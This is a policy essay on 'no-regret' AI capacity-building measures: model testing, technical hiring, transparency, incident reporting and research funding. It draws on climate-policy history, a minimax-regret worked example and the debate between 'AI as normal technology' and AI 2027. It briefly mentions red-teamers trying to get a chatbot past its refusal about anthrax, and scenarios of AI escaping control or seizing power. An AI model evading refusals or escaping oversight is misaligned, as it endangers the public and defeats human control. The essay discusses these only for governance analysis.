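# No-regret capacity building for AI: measures that skeptics of dangerous capabilities might accept

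## What no-regret capacity building means and who has to accept it

No-regret capacity building is an approach to governing artificial intelligence (AI) while people still disagree about how dangerous it will become. Capacity building means giving institutions the staff, information, tools and legal channels to act later, without restricting AI development now. A measure is no-regret if it leaves us better off than doing nothing in every future considered, including one in which the feared danger never comes. Supporters of such measures, which include government testing of AI models, say that people on both sides of the argument about dangerous AI can back them without first resolving their disagreement.

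Some researchers expect AI to help terrorists make weapons, or to escape human control, within a few years. Others think those abilities are decades away or will never exist. This disagreement won't be settled soon. Governments have to choose a policy in the meantime, and waiting delays institutions that take years to build. Even a simple inventory can stall. In November 2020, the White House budget office asked federal agencies to list, by May 2021, the laws that let them regulate AI. About two years after that deadline, CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that studies technology and security, still knew of no result.

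### Where the phrase comes from

There was a similar argument over climate policy around 1990, when governments did not know how far the planet would warm. In January 1989 the US secretary of state, James Baker, told the new Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, that the world probably could not wait for certainty before acting. He also wanted the first steps to be justifiable on their own merits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *40-Nation Environmental Panel*. Energy efficiency was the standard example because it would cut both carbon dioxide emissions and dependence on foreign oil. A year later President George H. W. Bush (1990) gave the IPCC a list of American steps that "make sense on their own merits", including a revised Clean Air Act and a plan to plant a billion trees a year.

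That November, the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, gave a similar list in her *Speech at the Second World Climate Conference*. She said that many of these steps would be sensible in any event, and that the latest vogue was to call them "no regrets" policies.

Thatcher also called them a premium on insurance, but insurance is a low-regret measure because it leaves the buyer slightly worse off in some futures and much better off in others. Someone who insures a house that never burns down has spent the money and gained only peace of mind. Thatcher reconciled the two descriptions by arguing that the measures would bring cleaner air, less acid rain and lower energy bills even if the gloomier forecasts proved wrong. AI policy has the same ambiguity. Many measures now called "no regret" are really low-regret, and telling the two apart requires comparing each measure with doing nothing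 in each possible future.

The climate policies were easy to accept, and American presidents of both parties adopted them, partly because they needed no new regulatory powers from Congress. But the policies fell well short. The Bush administration's action plan of December 1992, which consisted mostly of research and voluntary programmes, forecast that US greenhouse gas emissions would rise by 1.4 to 6% between 1990 and 2000. They rose by 14.3%, even though the Clinton administration had expanded the programmes. Clinton's officials mainly blamed unexpected economic growth and Congress's failure to fund the plans in full. Bert Bolin, the chairman of the IPCC, had warned in 1989 that energy efficiency was critically important but would not be enough.

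Another difference between climate and AI measures is that a tree takes carbon out of the air without further action, while a government testing office makes AI systems safer only if somebody acts on what it finds. Today's AI proposals more closely resemble the less famous items in those speeches, such as the increase of nearly 60% that Bush announced for US research on global change, or the Hadley Centre, which Britain founded in 1990 to improve climate prediction.

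### Five families of measures

The AI measures that people defend in this way fall into five families:

- Model testing, in which government staff examine AI models for dangerous abilities. In May 2026, for example, the US government's testing office announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology.
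- Technical hiring, which brings people who understand these models into public service. The British government's testing body has more than 100 technical staff, some of them formerly senior people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, by the AI Security Institute's own count.
- Transparency duties, which are legal obligations on developers to publish or file information about their models and safety practices. A law might, for instance, make a company publish how it checks a new model for dangerous abilities.
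- Incident reporting, which collects accounts of harms and of near misses, meaning events that could have caused serious harm but did not. CSET proposed a common federal framework with a threshold high enough to leave out an AI that jams a printer and shreds a piece of paper.
- Research funding, which pays for work that companies might not do or might not publish. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a US programme, gives researchers shared computing power, data and models, and the National Science Foundation, as NSF's *Super Intelligence* puts it, is a major federal funder of the field.

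Two public bodies come up often in this field. The American one is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, within the Department of Commerce. Until June 2025 it was called the US AI Safety Institute. SSTI, an organisation that follows American innovation policy, reported at the time that the department had changed the institute's priorities along with its name, and that it was to be industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research. By October 2026 the administration had renamed it again. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out its tasks under the new name. The administration uses "super intelligence" or "SI" to mean AI of every kind. The tasks have hardly changed, and most documents from 2025 and 2026 use the older abbreviation, CAISI.

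CAISI has no power to compel anyone. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and runs unclassified evaluations, focusing on what NIST calls demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models and represents the United States against foreign regulation it considers burdensome. This odd combination of jobs probably helps explain why an office that originally had "safety" in its name has kept the support of an administration that dislikes regulating AI.

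The office's current work bears directly on the dispute about danger. On 24 November 2026 it asked for public comment on draft practices for measuring "uplift", the subject of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. If a model gives a would-be poisoner nothing beyond what a library gives, the uplift is zero, even if the conversation looks alarming. But this kind of capacity depends on a small number of people, who can move to other jobs. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to transfer three of the office's senior officials.

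The British body is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which describes itself as a research organisation that aims to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. Its own website puts it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but the government's central site lists it as part of the Cabinet Office. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the institute's experts trying to trick a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax, then turning to a custom algorithm when the chatbot refused.

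These offices test models from frontier developers, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Laws that single out frontier developers define them by the computing power they use and the revenue they earn.

### Capacity and restriction

None of the five families, as its supporters describe it, stops a company from training or releasing a model. Restrictive policies do, for example by requiring a licence to build powerful AI or by forbidding developers to release a model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with suitable hardware run it. Policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI are called nonproliferation, a term borrowed from nuclear weapons.

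In "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A licensing scheme motivated by fear of superintelligence rests on such a belief. Funding defences against AI risks takes away nobody's freedom, so it doesn't have to meet that standard, and a skeptic has less reason to object to it. Their list of no-regret policies includes four of the five families, all except government model testing.

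The line between capacity building and restriction is less clear in practice. Transparency duties and incident reporting count as capacity building because they leave a company free to build what it likes, but they are compulsory, and complying with them takes staff time that the company would rather spend on something else.

Government testing can also turn into licensing. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". A classified threshold determines which models the order covers, and Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets that threshold and decides which models meet it. If companies came to feel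 that they could not release a model until the government had finished testing it, they would in effect need a licence, although no law required one.

### Three kinds of skeptic

The word "skeptic" covers people who hold quite different views. Capability skeptics doubt that AI has, or will soon have, the abilities that arguments about catastrophic risk depend on. Others think that talk of catastrophe distracts from harm AI is already doing. Still others oppose regulation regardless of what AI can do. A person can hold two of these views, but none implies another.

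Skeptics of AI capabilities can reasonably doubt less than they once could. In October 2026 OpenAI released a broad range of new mathematical results from a model it kept in-house. A month later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, verified the result.

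So skeptics now doubt whether such feats carry over to anything else. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but gives reasons not to generalise from it. Alpöge guided the work for months. The work relied on a library of more than two million lines of formalised mathematics, which has no equivalent in biology or business. Above all, a computer can check a proof but not most of what people do for a living. Marcus likens the result to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which was astonishing but led to little outside chess.

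Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI catastrophe for decades, starts from nearly the same observation but ends up terrified. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky expects the methods to work on anything that one can definitely test, including improving AI itself. Both men attribute the success to checkable answers, but they disagree about how many real-world problems have them. On this point the skeptical case looks weaker for hacking than for biological weapons, because a program can tell at once whether an attack got in, while testing a biological weapon requires laboratory work.

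No theorem can refute Narayanan and Kapoor's version of the doubt. They expect AI to become far more advanced than it is today, but they deny that new abilities quickly produce large effects, because people and organisations take decades to adapt to a technology.

Capability skeptics can have their own reasons to want some of the five families of measures. When OpenAI released its mathematics in October, Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, complained that the company had not disclosed its procedure, the system's architecture or its failure rate. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the work was a step toward general intelligence or a clever trick confined to mathematics. Someone who suspects hype has reason to want disclosure and independent tests. But Marcus was asking for the ordinary standards of science, and a skeptic could support those without supporting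 a legal duty to meet them.

Critics who care most about present harms object to where attention and money go, and some of them may think AI is very capable. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives good examples of the harms that worry them. A tool that the health-records company Epic sold to predict sepsis missed two thirds of cases in hospitals and swamped doctors with false alarms. A New York City chatbot told businesses to break the law. CSET has argued that the first steps can be very similar whether the concern is AI's current limitations or its future risks. Its own incident-reporting proposal supports this, since it covers healthcare, hiring, education and policing. But a reporting system that accepted only near-catastrophes would never have recorded the sepsis tool's failures, and these critics would be right to see no benefit in it. CSET was also urging Congress to adopt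 its own recommendations, so its argument is poor evidence that the critics agree.

Opponents of regulation are the hardest to win over with evidence about AI, because they object to the government's role in it. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that some opponents of California's AI safety bill were companies protecting their own interests, while others were scholars and advocates of progress. In Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, many in the second group felt that the state was exceeding its legitimate authority, based on premises they did not share. This is an impression from people who followed the debate closely, not a survey finding. If it is right, these opponents could accept a research grant or a better-staffed agency, at least until they suspected that the agency's real purpose was to prepare the licences they had fought.

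A claim that "skeptics support this" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which skeptics and which version of the measure. As the climate programmes of the 1990s showed, acceptance is also only half of what supporters promise. The other half is a shorter response time, meaning the time from the appearance of a dangerous capability or incident to an effective countermeasure. The questions are whether these measures shorten that time, and whether people who doubt the danger, resent the talk of it, or distrust the government that would respond to it accept them.

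## How to test whether a measure carries no regret

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) briefly describes the standard way economists compare a measure with doing nothing across several possible futures. Dominitz and Manski are skeptics of a sort themselves, since they see no sign that today's machine learning will outdo humans at drawing conclusions from incomplete data.

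### The procedure

1. List the futures. The list should include whatever each side of the dispute can show to be realistic. Leaving out a realistic future can make a useful option look pointless, while adding fanciful ones can make it impossible to rule anything out.
2. List the options, including doing nothing. Stronger options belong on the list too, because a measure can beat inaction and still fall far short of something else.
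3. Estimate each payoff, meaning the net result for society of one option in one future after subtracting every cost. These are partly guesses, because nobody can observe what would have happened under an option that the government turned down. A range is more honest than a single number.
4. Compare the options. If one option does at least as well as another in every future, and better in at least one, economists say that it dominates the other. Almost all of them agree on discarding dominated options. They disagree about how to choose among the rest.

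Many of the rules for that last choice use regret. The regret of an option in a given future is the best payoff available in that future minus the payoff of the option chosen. If w(c, s) is the payoff of option c in future s, then:

regret(c, s) = max over all options d of w(d, s) − w(c, s)

Regret is never negative, and it is zero only when no other option on the list would have done better.

People who defend an AI measure as no-regret normally mean that it beats doing nothing in every future. Taken literally, "no regret" is a much stricter test that hardly any measure could pass, because the measure would have to be the best option on the list whatever happened. Dominitz and Manski quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote that "situations in which a best decision rule exists are rare and uninteresting".

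### A worked example

The numbers below are invented, and the units are arbitrary. Capacity building has side benefits, such as helping agencies avoid faulty software, that are worth slightly more than it costs. Restricting AI development prevents more harm than capacity building if dangerous capabilities appear, but sacrifices useful products if they don't.

| Payoff | AI stays ordinary | Danger comes |
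|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −1000 |
| Build capacity | 1 | −600 |
| Restrict development | −400 | −300 |

Building capacity has a higher payoff than doing nothing in both futures, by 1 in one and by 400 in the other, so it is a no-regret measure in the usual sense. But if danger comes, restriction has the highest payoff, at −300. A government that had only built capacity would get 300 less than that, so its regret would be 300.

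| Regret | AI stays ordinary | Danger comes | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 700 | 700 |
| Build capacity | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Restrict development | 401 | 0 | 401 |

In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest, a rule now known as minimax regret. In the example, a government using this rule would build capacity. Savage was reacting to an older rule, maximin, which compares only the worst payoff of each option. A government using maximin would restrict development, because the worst payoff from restriction is −400, compared with −1000 and −600 for the other two options.

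*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods in climate economics, describes maximin as often too conservative and minimax regret as less so. Anderson and Zachary (2022) explain why in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*. If a disaster would do almost the same damage whatever we choose, maximin would let a tiny difference within that disaster determine the choice, even if the chosen option did much worse in all the other futures. Minimax regret avoids this because regret leaves out the damage that no option could have prevented.

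The choice in the example depends, though, on how much restriction costs when AI stays ordinary. If it cost only 200, its largest regret would fall from 401 to 201, and minimax regret would favour restriction over capacity. The choice switches at a cost of 299. So even people who agree about the danger can reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about how much harm restriction does when the danger never comes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that drastic measures premised on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

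The no-regret claim depends on capacity's payoff of 1 in the table when AI stays ordinary. If capacity has no side benefits and costs 1, its payoff in that future is −1. That is worse than doing nothing, so capacity is only a low-regret measure. Its largest regret is still 300, so it is still the minimax-regret choice. The policy may be just as sensible, but a supporter can no longer tell a skeptic that it is worthwhile even if AI stays ordinary.

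Climate economists dealt with this by not counting the disputed benefit. *No Regrets Options*, a section of the IPCC's third assessment report, defines such options, by convention, as ones whose benefits are large enough to offset their costs even without counting avoided climate damage. Another IPCC passage lists lower energy bills and less local pollution among the benefits that count. By the same rule, an AI testing office would get no credit for preventing a catastrophe and would have to justify its budget by uses that a skeptic also values.

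The IPCC passage also suggests asking why nobody has already taken a measure that pays for itself. A no-regret option can exist only where markets or institutions are failing. Studies that assumed an efficient economy therefore always found that cutting emissions had a cost, while studies of actual practices in the energy sector sometimes found savings. Someone who calls an AI measure no-regret should be able to name the failure it corrects. In technical hiring, the failure might be a recruitment process so slow that the government loses engineers whose work would have repaid their salaries.

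### Why it helps to leave out probabilities

Many skeptics reject the estimates of AI risk that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would use. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that putting numbers on speculation gives it undeserved authority. They want policies that fit a range of risk estimates and help on balance even if the risk is negligible.

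Comparing a measure with doing nothing meets that standard. If p is the probability that danger comes, the average advantage of capacity over doing nothing in the example is:

(1 − p) × 1 + p × 400

This is positive for every p, so someone who puts the danger at one in a million and someone who puts it at one in two should both prefer building capacity to doing nothing, even if they don't agree on the probability.

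Without the side benefits, the advantage becomes −(1 − p) + 400p, which is positive only if p is greater than 1 in 401, or about 0.25%. The supporter now has to persuade the skeptic that the risk is above a particular number, even if that number seems low, and this is the argument that the no-regret approach is supposed to avoid.

Minimax regret doesn't use probabilities either, but I would not expect a skeptic to find it neutral.

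Minimax regret gives every future on the list full weight, however unlikely it is. In the version where restriction costs 200, the rule leads to restriction, yet anyone who puts the probability of the dangerous future below about 40% would expect to do better with capacity. Supporters of the rule can reply that people who refuse to put a number on the danger can't dismiss it as improbable. This has some force against Narayanan and Kapoor, who describe their predictions as the median outcome without attaching probabilities. But the reply works only against someone who accepts that the dangerous future belongs on the list. As Anderson and Zachary point out, planners who use minimax rules often replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

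Adding an option nobody would choose can also change which of the other options wins under minimax regret, as Anderson and Zachary prove. Suppose someone adds a worldwide halt to AI development to the original example, with payoffs of −2000 if AI stays ordinary and −100 if danger comes. The halt is never chosen, because its largest regret is 2001. But it raises the best payoff available in the dangerous future, which raises the largest regret of capacity from 300 to 500. The largest regret of restriction stays at 401, so restriction now wins. A lobbyist could exploit this by proposing an extreme option. The comparison with doing nothing does not change, because capacity still beats inaction by 1 if AI stays ordinary and by 400 if danger comes.

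Whether a measure counts as no-regret depends on which futures are on the list. An opponent can defeat any no-regret claim by adding a future in which the measure does harm, and a supporter can save one by leaving such a future out. The two sides should therefore agree on the futures before anyone estimates a payoff.

Judging measures one at a time can also mislead. Anderson and Zachary describe two identical projects, each of which costs 3 in one future and saves 4 in another. Minimax regret favours each project when it is considered alone. When the two are considered together, the maximum regret is 8 for doing neither, 6 for doing both and 4 for doing one, so the rule selects only one. Comparing each measure with doing nothing avoids this problem as long as the payoffs add up. They won't if a testing office, an incident-reporting system and a research programme compete for the same few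 engineers.

Public bodies use minimax regret despite these faults. When Anderson and Zachary were writing, Britain's National Grid used it every year to help decide which reinforcements to the electricity network to start. A clear procedure is attractive when the decision will enrich some firms and not others. The rule also does not always lead to mild measures. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies it to climate policies under different models of the world and finds that accounting for uncertainty between models leads to faster emissions cuts.

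Capacity building does not fully fit the method, because Anderson and Zachary assume a one-time decision that does not affect which future occurs. But the purpose of capacity is to improve later decisions. The −600 in the example depends on somebody acting on what the new office discovers. If nobody did, the figure should be close to −1000. Building capacity might also make some futures more likely, including the stricter control that some opponents fear.

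### Costs that "no regret" claims leave out

According to the IPCC passage, most climate studies that used the idea of no regret left out some of the external and implementation costs. Claims that AI measures carry no regret can have the same flaw. A measure can divert money and staff, add compliance work or fix rules too early, all of which reduce its benefit even if AI never becomes dangerous. It can also give false reassurance or displace stronger action, which does harm if AI becomes dangerous.

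A budget includes salaries and computers but leaves out the work that the staff would otherwise have done. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Winter and Bullock (2026) want governments to hire more top technical people than current rules require, so that a reserve is ready for an emergency. If the emergency never comes, those people could have spent years on something more useful. They also suggest a reserve corps of experts who keep their private-sector jobs until the government calls them in. Much less of their other work would then be lost if no emergency came, although part-time reservists would probably know less about how the government works.

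Compliance costs are easy to understate. The Biden administration proposed a rule requiring developers of the most advanced models to report to the Commerce Department, and Winter and Bullock put the total burden at about five companies each sending one email every few months. But for each email, a company would have had to compile the results of safety tests and the measures protecting the model's weights, which is much more work if it doesn't already keep such records. The companies' responses to the public consultation support Winter and Bullock to some extent, because none of those affected objected to the basic idea, though OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the content and frequency of the reports.

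Rules can also become outdated almost immediately. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading reasoning model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Correcting the threshold would have taken a new bill. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions, while CSET suggested reviewing incident-reporting requirements about every six months at first. Both remedies make a bad rule less likely to last, but letting an agency redefine who is covered gives it more discretion, which opponents of regulation dislike.

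False reassurance could make a measure worse than nothing. Suppose a government office tests a model, misses a dangerous ability and announces that it has no concerns. Customers and legislators may then take fewer precautions than if there had been no test. In the worked example, the payoff of capacity in the dangerous future could fall below −1000, and the no-regret claim would fail. An office can reduce this risk by publishing what its tests did not cover.

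Overstating a danger can also do harm. Leicht (2024) recalls in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that campaigners used the vivid example of AI-assisted pathogens to interest policymakers, some of whom came away thinking the threat was more urgent than the evidence then justified. When studies suggested that current biological risks were limited, the campaigners lost credibility, which made their next warning easier to ignore.

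Displacement happens when a modest measure takes the place of a stronger one. Legislators who have funded a testing office may feel that they have dealt with AI, much as the voluntary climate programmes of the 1990s let governments show activity while emissions rose. The IPCC passage includes a broader definition that would address this, under which a no-regret policy must not rule out even better outcomes later, but according to the passage, climate researchers had not adopted it. If building capacity made restriction politically impossible, the regret of 300 in the example would be a real loss.

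Winter and Bullock answer that people who want stricter rules can support capacity building now and keep campaigning for the rest. Leicht goes further and argues that the early push for binding rules did the damage, because it used up goodwill and opponents learned to organise in response, while the new AI safety institutes gained expertise with almost no political backlash. He accepts that his argument is weaker if dangerous abilities arrive in sudden jumps, without smaller incidents as warnings. There may then be no later chance to adopt the stronger measure.

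### Radical optionality and what it assumes

Winter and Bullock propose a strategy they call "radical optionality", in which governments avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well if it becomes necessary. The measures include reporting and transparency duties, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, better hiring, and stronger security against the theft of model weights. The strategy is radical in scale, since they think governments should be willing to spend almost any amount of money, effort and political capital on this preparation, as long as it doesn't hold back innovation.

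The published essay rests on four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years. "Transformative" means setting off a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how best to manage them.
- A technology with that much impact, and with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
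- Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so society cannot wait until the abilities exist.

The institute's announcement, LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026), has the same four. A preview page for Winter and Bullock's essay adds a fifth, that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. The argument is stronger without it, because someone who expects AI to do more harm than good can still want a competent government. The published essay also says that there is no scientifically certain way to weigh the benefits against the risks.

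A capability skeptic would most obviously reject the ten-year possibility, and Winter and Bullock say that defending it is beyond the scope of their essay. Some skeptics would also reject the conclusion that society cannot wait. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the effects of new abilities spread slowly, a government could start building institutions after those abilities appeared and still have time. Skeptics are less likely to dispute the need for oversight, because they can agree that a revolutionary technology would need supervision while doubting that one is coming. Opponents of regulation are more likely to dispute that need.

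Winter and Bullock describe their programme as low-regret. They write that their policies would "mostly be redundant" if progress levels off and transformative AI is clearly not coming, and they expect taxpayers to bear the costs. They argue that the spending is justified even if a measure has a 95% chance of wasting the money, because a 5% chance of improving the most important invention in history would repay it a thousand times over.

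That reasoning is sound if one accepts the 5%, but it gives people who reject such estimates little reason to agree. The call for almost unlimited spending makes this problem worse, because a more expensive programme is justified only if danger is more likely. In the worked example, a capacity programme that cost 1 and had no side benefits was worth having if the probability of danger was above 1 in 401. If the programme cost 200 when AI stayed ordinary, and still held the loss to 600 when danger came, the probability would have to be above 1 in 3.

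In an article about the essay, Bullock (2026) says he won't try to persuade readers who are certain that advanced AI is hype, but that even a small chance of advanced AI makes the case overwhelming. He also mentions a benefit that doesn't depend on the danger being real. If rapid progress causes a surge in public demand for regulation, companies may prefer a government that can respond in a competent and targeted way.

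This suggests adding a third future to the list, in which AI stays ordinary but the public becomes frightened anyway. A skeptic who thinks the talk of catastrophe is overblown should take that future seriously, since frightened legislators with no expert staff could easily pass the restrictive laws the skeptic most wants to avoid. In that future, capacity might be worthwhile even without dangerous AI. That would depend on how the new experts behaved, and Bullock admits he can't promise that agencies given new tools won't start imagining problems to use them on.

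## What the "AI as normal technology" authors recommend and where safety advocates agree

Winter and Bullock's case depends on the chance that transformative AI will come soon. Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, don't rely on that premise, but they recommend many of the same measures. They explain why in Part IV of "AI as Normal Technology," which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025.

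### How Narayanan and Kapoor choose policies

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that governments face a dilemma, which compromise is unlikely to resolve because a measure that reduces one danger from AI can increase another. If AI might escape human control, it seems safest to leave it with a few companies that governments can watch. But if the greater danger is people using AI for terrorism, cyberwar or exploitation, concentrating it makes things worse, and governments should spread both the technology and the power that comes with it.

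An ordinary cost-benefit analysis weights each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Insurers can estimate those probabilities from past accidents, and poker players can calculate them because they know what is in the deck. There is no such record or precise model for AI catastrophe, so forecasts are personal judgements, and they often differ by orders of magnitude.

Agreeing on a probability wouldn't be enough either. Someone who counts all the future people whom extinction would prevent from living can let that outcome outweigh all the others. Nobody knows the policies' effects either, or in some cases even whether they help or harm. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect, for example, that restricting access to AI makes catastrophe more likely. This uncertainty is also a problem for their own position, because calling a measure no-regret depends on knowing whether it helps or harms.

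"AI as Normal Technology" sets two requirements for policies instead of relying on probabilities. Value pluralism means preferring policies that people with very different values can accept. Robustness means that a policy should help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind it turn out to be wrong. Robustness is slightly weaker than the no-regret test. A harmless warning system that nobody ever needed would be robust, but it would fail the no-regret test because of its cost.

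"AI as Normal Technology" also recommends that governments treat better evidence as a goal in itself. Very little is known, for instance, about how attackers use AI, and the main incident database draws on news reports, so it contains only what journalists chose to cover. Governments could fund research on such questions, require monitoring of AI's uses and failures, and tell researchers what evidence would help. Which questions to fund is a separate dispute. A policy with some other purpose can also affect how much evidence is available, which is a reason for or against it. Open models, for example, let outsiders study the risks but may make it harder to see what people do with them.

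"AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience as its overall strategy, which means preparing society beforehand to limit the harm when a shock comes. The idea comes from Marchant and Stevens, who described resilience as one of four ways to govern a new technology. Two of the others, risk analysis and precaution, come before deployment, and they suit AI badly because its risks are hard to identify in advance. The third, liability, makes someone pay after the harm is done, but it can be hard to establish what caused the harm, and the fear of lawsuits can discourage development. Resilience covers preparation for accidents and attacks, and also for events that have not yet hurt anyone, such as the theft of a powerful model's weights.

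### Their four groups of measures

Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups:

- Broad protection for society. This means strengthening the foundations of democracy, especially those that AI weakens, such as a free press and equitable labour markets.
- Technical and institutional capacity. This includes research on AI risks, transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, technical expertise in government, international cooperation, public understanding of AI, and more trust within the AI community.
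- Defences that help whatever AI becomes. Examples are early warning systems, protection against known risks, incentives for defenders such as software developers to use AI, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers, and a duty to report harmful events.
- Measures that help if AI is a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. These are competition between developers, open models, wide access to AI for defence, and several regulators, ideally competing with one another, in place of one.

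"AI as Normal Technology" calls the first three groups of measures "no regret". That is easy to believe of cheap measures like protecting whistleblowers, but harder to believe of protecting society in general. Making labour markets more equitable could take large and contested programmes, and people who think those programmes do harm would regret them in any future. So part of the list may fail the paper's own requirement that people with very different values can accept a policy.

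Promoting open models and competition isn't a no-regret measure, because whether it helps or harms depends on how AI develops. If AI remains a normal technology, an open model gives a hospital's security staff tools as good as the attackers'. If a model could escape control, nobody could recall it once its weights were public. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing these measures anyway, cautiously and for now, while governments prepare to change policy. That advice works only if someone notices in time that the course of AI has changed.

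"AI as Normal Technology" rejects nonproliferation. It argues that many organisations already know how to build capable models, and that the cost is trivial for a state and keeps falling. A government trying to limit access would need increasingly harsh measures, and criminals would ignore its licences. Limiting access successfully would also create new risks. If many applications relied on the same few models, one flaw would expose them all, much as computer worms exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only researchers inside a few companies could study the models closely, and a single leak could undo the protection.

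Narayanan and Kapoor would rather focus defences on the steps an attacker can't avoid. A bioterrorist needs dangerous materials and equipment whether the instructions come from a chatbot or a website, so controls on those supplies work in both cases. This argument is stronger against permanently restricting access to AI models than against a short delay, which could give defenders time to prepare.

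### The reply from the authors of "AI 2027"

Two weeks before that essay came out, a small nonprofit called the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a scenario in which companies automate AI research and the AI race ends in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Readers soon treated the two works as opposites. The nonprofit replied to the essay later in 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

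Its authors expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, to begin within two to ten years. They think this would remove most of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to slow AI down. Yet they found that many of the pair's recommendations matched their own, including transparency requirements, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and international cooperation. They called the pair "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents".

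One of their objections concerns "speculative risk", their term for a danger whose true probability might be zero and where further research could settle the question. An example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor put in the same category catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its makers never intended. They think nuclear war is different because further observation is unlikely to tell us whether it will happen.

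The AI 2027 authors take this as advice to give misalignment less attention, though they admit that Narayanan and Kapoor make no explicit recommendation. They reply that forecasts of nuclear war are subjective too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter at 40% or more. Two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold over the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. These disagreements show that nuclear risk is also hard to estimate, though the AI 2027 authors accept that AI risk is harder.

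They also argue that acting on the distinction would be dangerous even if it were sound. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated from its spread in Wuhan and expected a pandemic, while "base-raters" thought that this required too many unproven assumptions. People who waited for proof acted too late. The example is a good argument against doing nothing, but it is less effective against Narayanan and Kapoor, who propose roughly the kind of preparation for AI that both groups could have supported for the virus, such as more testing and a larger stock of masks.

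Critics also object to waiting. Narayanan and Kapoor don't try to plan for what might follow their "normal" period, just as nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have planned for electricity. They give no dates, so their critics guess from the analogy that the next stage is 50 to 100 years away, and argue that even this wouldn't justify waiting. People now wish that earlier generations had built more houses and nuclear power stations, and had prescribed fewer antibiotics. A danger to our children justifies some basic precautions today. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that, since most of the measures they recommend are such precautions, but the two sides disagree about precautions with serious downsides.

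The AI 2027 authors doubt that spreading AI widely makes a society more resilient. They argue that a government could cut off a terrorist group's money more quickly in a system with a few large banks than in one with thousands of cryptocurrencies, and that defensive AI would not protect a defender whose own system is misaligned. But they say they don't want to ban open models while leaving companies alone. They expect companies' models to become dangerous first, and favour rules for those companies and treaties between countries.

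Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that this reply mostly didn't address their argument. They argued that self-improvement would not produce superintelligence, because the main obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI are outside the system, where a better design can't remove them. In a footnote, they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if companies achieved self-improvement. They thought common ground on policy mattered more than shared beliefs. They saw little hope for radical measures if governments couldn't carry out the easy ones that both sides wanted.

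Narayanan and Kapoor also objected to being called AI skeptics, since they had compared AI to electricity in the second sentence of their essay. They expect AI to transform the economy, so someone who thinks AI is a bubble may not share their support for measures such as a government testing office.

### The joint essay of November 2025

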